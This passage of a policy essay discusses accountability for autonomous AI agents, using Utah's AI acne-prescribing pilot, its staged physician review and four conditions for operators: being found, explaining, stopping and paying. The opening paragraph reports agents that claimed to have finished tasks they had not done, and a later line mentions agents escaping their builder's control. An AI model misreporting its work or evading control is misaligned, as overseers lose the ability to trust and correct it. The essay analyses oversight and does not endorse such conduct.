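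The proposal requires more than a good set of instructions before an agent is deployed. Agents must also be able to follow an agenda, leave records that people can compare with it, and adapt when their operators revise it. Baum and colleagues think current agents do not adequately meet these requirements. They cite *Agents of Chaos*, in which some agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and cannot yet support it, operators should wait to deploy them. This is a demanding limit, but a better-designed agent could meet it without becoming any less autonomous.

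### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing how much supervision can be reduced while someone remains answerable. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes patients' first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the system produces a treatment plan in about 10 to 15 minutes. It may prescribe only approved medicines that patients apply to the skin.

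The American broadcaster gives the company's account of the three stages in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| Stage | What physicians review | What a physician can explain |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Why this patient received this medicine |
| Up to 500 patients | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Why the system was allowed to prescribe it, and whether it was right |
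| After that | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human | Why the system was allowed to prescribe it, but often nothing about the patient until a problem appears |

To move to the next stage, the system must agree with the physicians 95 per cent of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The agreement rate is the more useful test in the first stage, since the physicians would presumably block a dangerous prescription before it could hurt anyone. The safety record is also weak evidence about rare harm. Even if 500 patients used the system's prescriptions without a serious event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6 per cent.

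The monthly sample in the last stage is better at finding common errors than rare ones. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and makes the same mistake in ten of them. A 10 per cent sample has about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. If the system makes the mistake only once, the chance is 10 per cent. A physician would also see the case if the patient reported a side effect, but not if the patient stopped using the cream without reporting one.

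Supervision decreases at each stage, but the party who answers stays much the same. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription in the state's pilots carries a human physician's licence. The company must have malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure itself, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Patients keep their ordinary right to sue. An injured patient can therefore seek answers and compensation as easily in the last stage as in the first.

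Blame, however, differs between the stages. In the first stage, a physician who approves an obviously unsuitable medicine is at fault. In the last, the physician whose name is on the prescription may never have seen it. She can fairly answer for the rules she set for the system and for how she checked the sample, but blaming her for a bad prescription in the unsampled 90 per cent would make her a moral crumple zone. It would be fairer for the company to answer first, because it designed the system and profits from it.

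Doctors and campaigners have raised similar worries about Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen supported the board's call to suspend the pilot, and objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that clinicians remain liable while AI companies "seek to avoid equivalent accountability". Compulsory insurance partly meets this objection, but it cannot protect a physician from losing their medical licence.

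The state has since tightened one of Doctronic's conditions. The system used to qualify for lighter review after handling 250 prescriptions in total, but it now has to handle 250 within each group of medicines.

### A limit that depends on the operator

If watching is only one way of being able to answer, a rule could ask for the ability to answer and leave the operator to decide how much to watch. Such a rule would let an agent be as autonomous as its operator can make good on four conditions:

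- **Found:** an injured person can identify the operator, through a court if necessary.
- **Explain:** the operator has records that show what the agent did, what it was allowed to do and who allowed it.
- **Stop:** the operator can notice that something is wrong and halt the agent before the harm spreads far.
- **Pay:** the operator has enough money or insurance for the harm the agent could do before it stops.

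The last two conditions depend on each other. Let *r* be the harm a faulty agent does per hour, *t* the number of hours before its operator notices and stops it, and *P* the amount the operator can pay. If harm builds up steadily, the operator can cover it only if *r* × *t* is no more than *P*. Suppose a fault could make a billing agent overcharge customers by $20,000 an hour. If the firm checks once a day, customers could lose $480,000 before anyone notices. A firm that can pay only $100,000 must stop the agent within five hours. It could check more often, or it could extend that limit by slowing the agent down or buying more insurance. Constant supervision is the special case in which *t* is close to zero.

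The condition on stopping is harder to meet than it sounds, since even OpenAI reportedly lost control of agents it had built itself.

Nobody needs to approve each reversible purchase an agent makes, as long as a spending cap keeps mistakes within what the firm can afford. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent orders 40 office chairs instead of four. The seller knows which firm paid, the order history shows what happened, and the firm can block the agent's card and return the chairs for the cost of delivery. Some cheap actions can't be reversed, though. Andrew could easily have paid for a gym class, but he could not give the other customer their place back.

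A mistaken prescription is harder to stop, because patients can keep using the drug after the software is switched off. The time *t* runs until the last affected patient hears about the mistake. A weekly review and a reliable list of patients may be enough for a mild acne cream, but not for a drug that can kill within hours. Utah has so far excluded controlled substances and emergency care from its prescribing pilots, and the Utah Office of AI Policy says that the harder a harm is to undo, the less willing it is to test the AI.

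Some irreversible harms are complete before anyone could notice them. Suppose a hospital agent that controls a drug pump gives a patient a fatal dose. The hospital is easy to find, its records are complete, it stops the agent at once, and its insurer pays the family. It has met all four conditions, but the patient still dies. There may be a good case for making a nurse approve each change of dose, but the reason is to prevent the death, so it belongs with Mitchell and colleagues' concern about risk. Patients may also die while waiting for approval, and a car with one second to brake has no time to get it.

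Where approval would help, the person who gives it needs enough time and information to refuse. If the hospital can't provide that, it should take the function away from the agent, because a nurse who clicks through hundreds of requests adds little protection but can still be blamed when something goes wrong. If an action could cause a catastrophe that no operator or insurer could pay for, the agent fails the condition on payment even under close supervision, because a supervisor's approval does not increase what the operator can pay.
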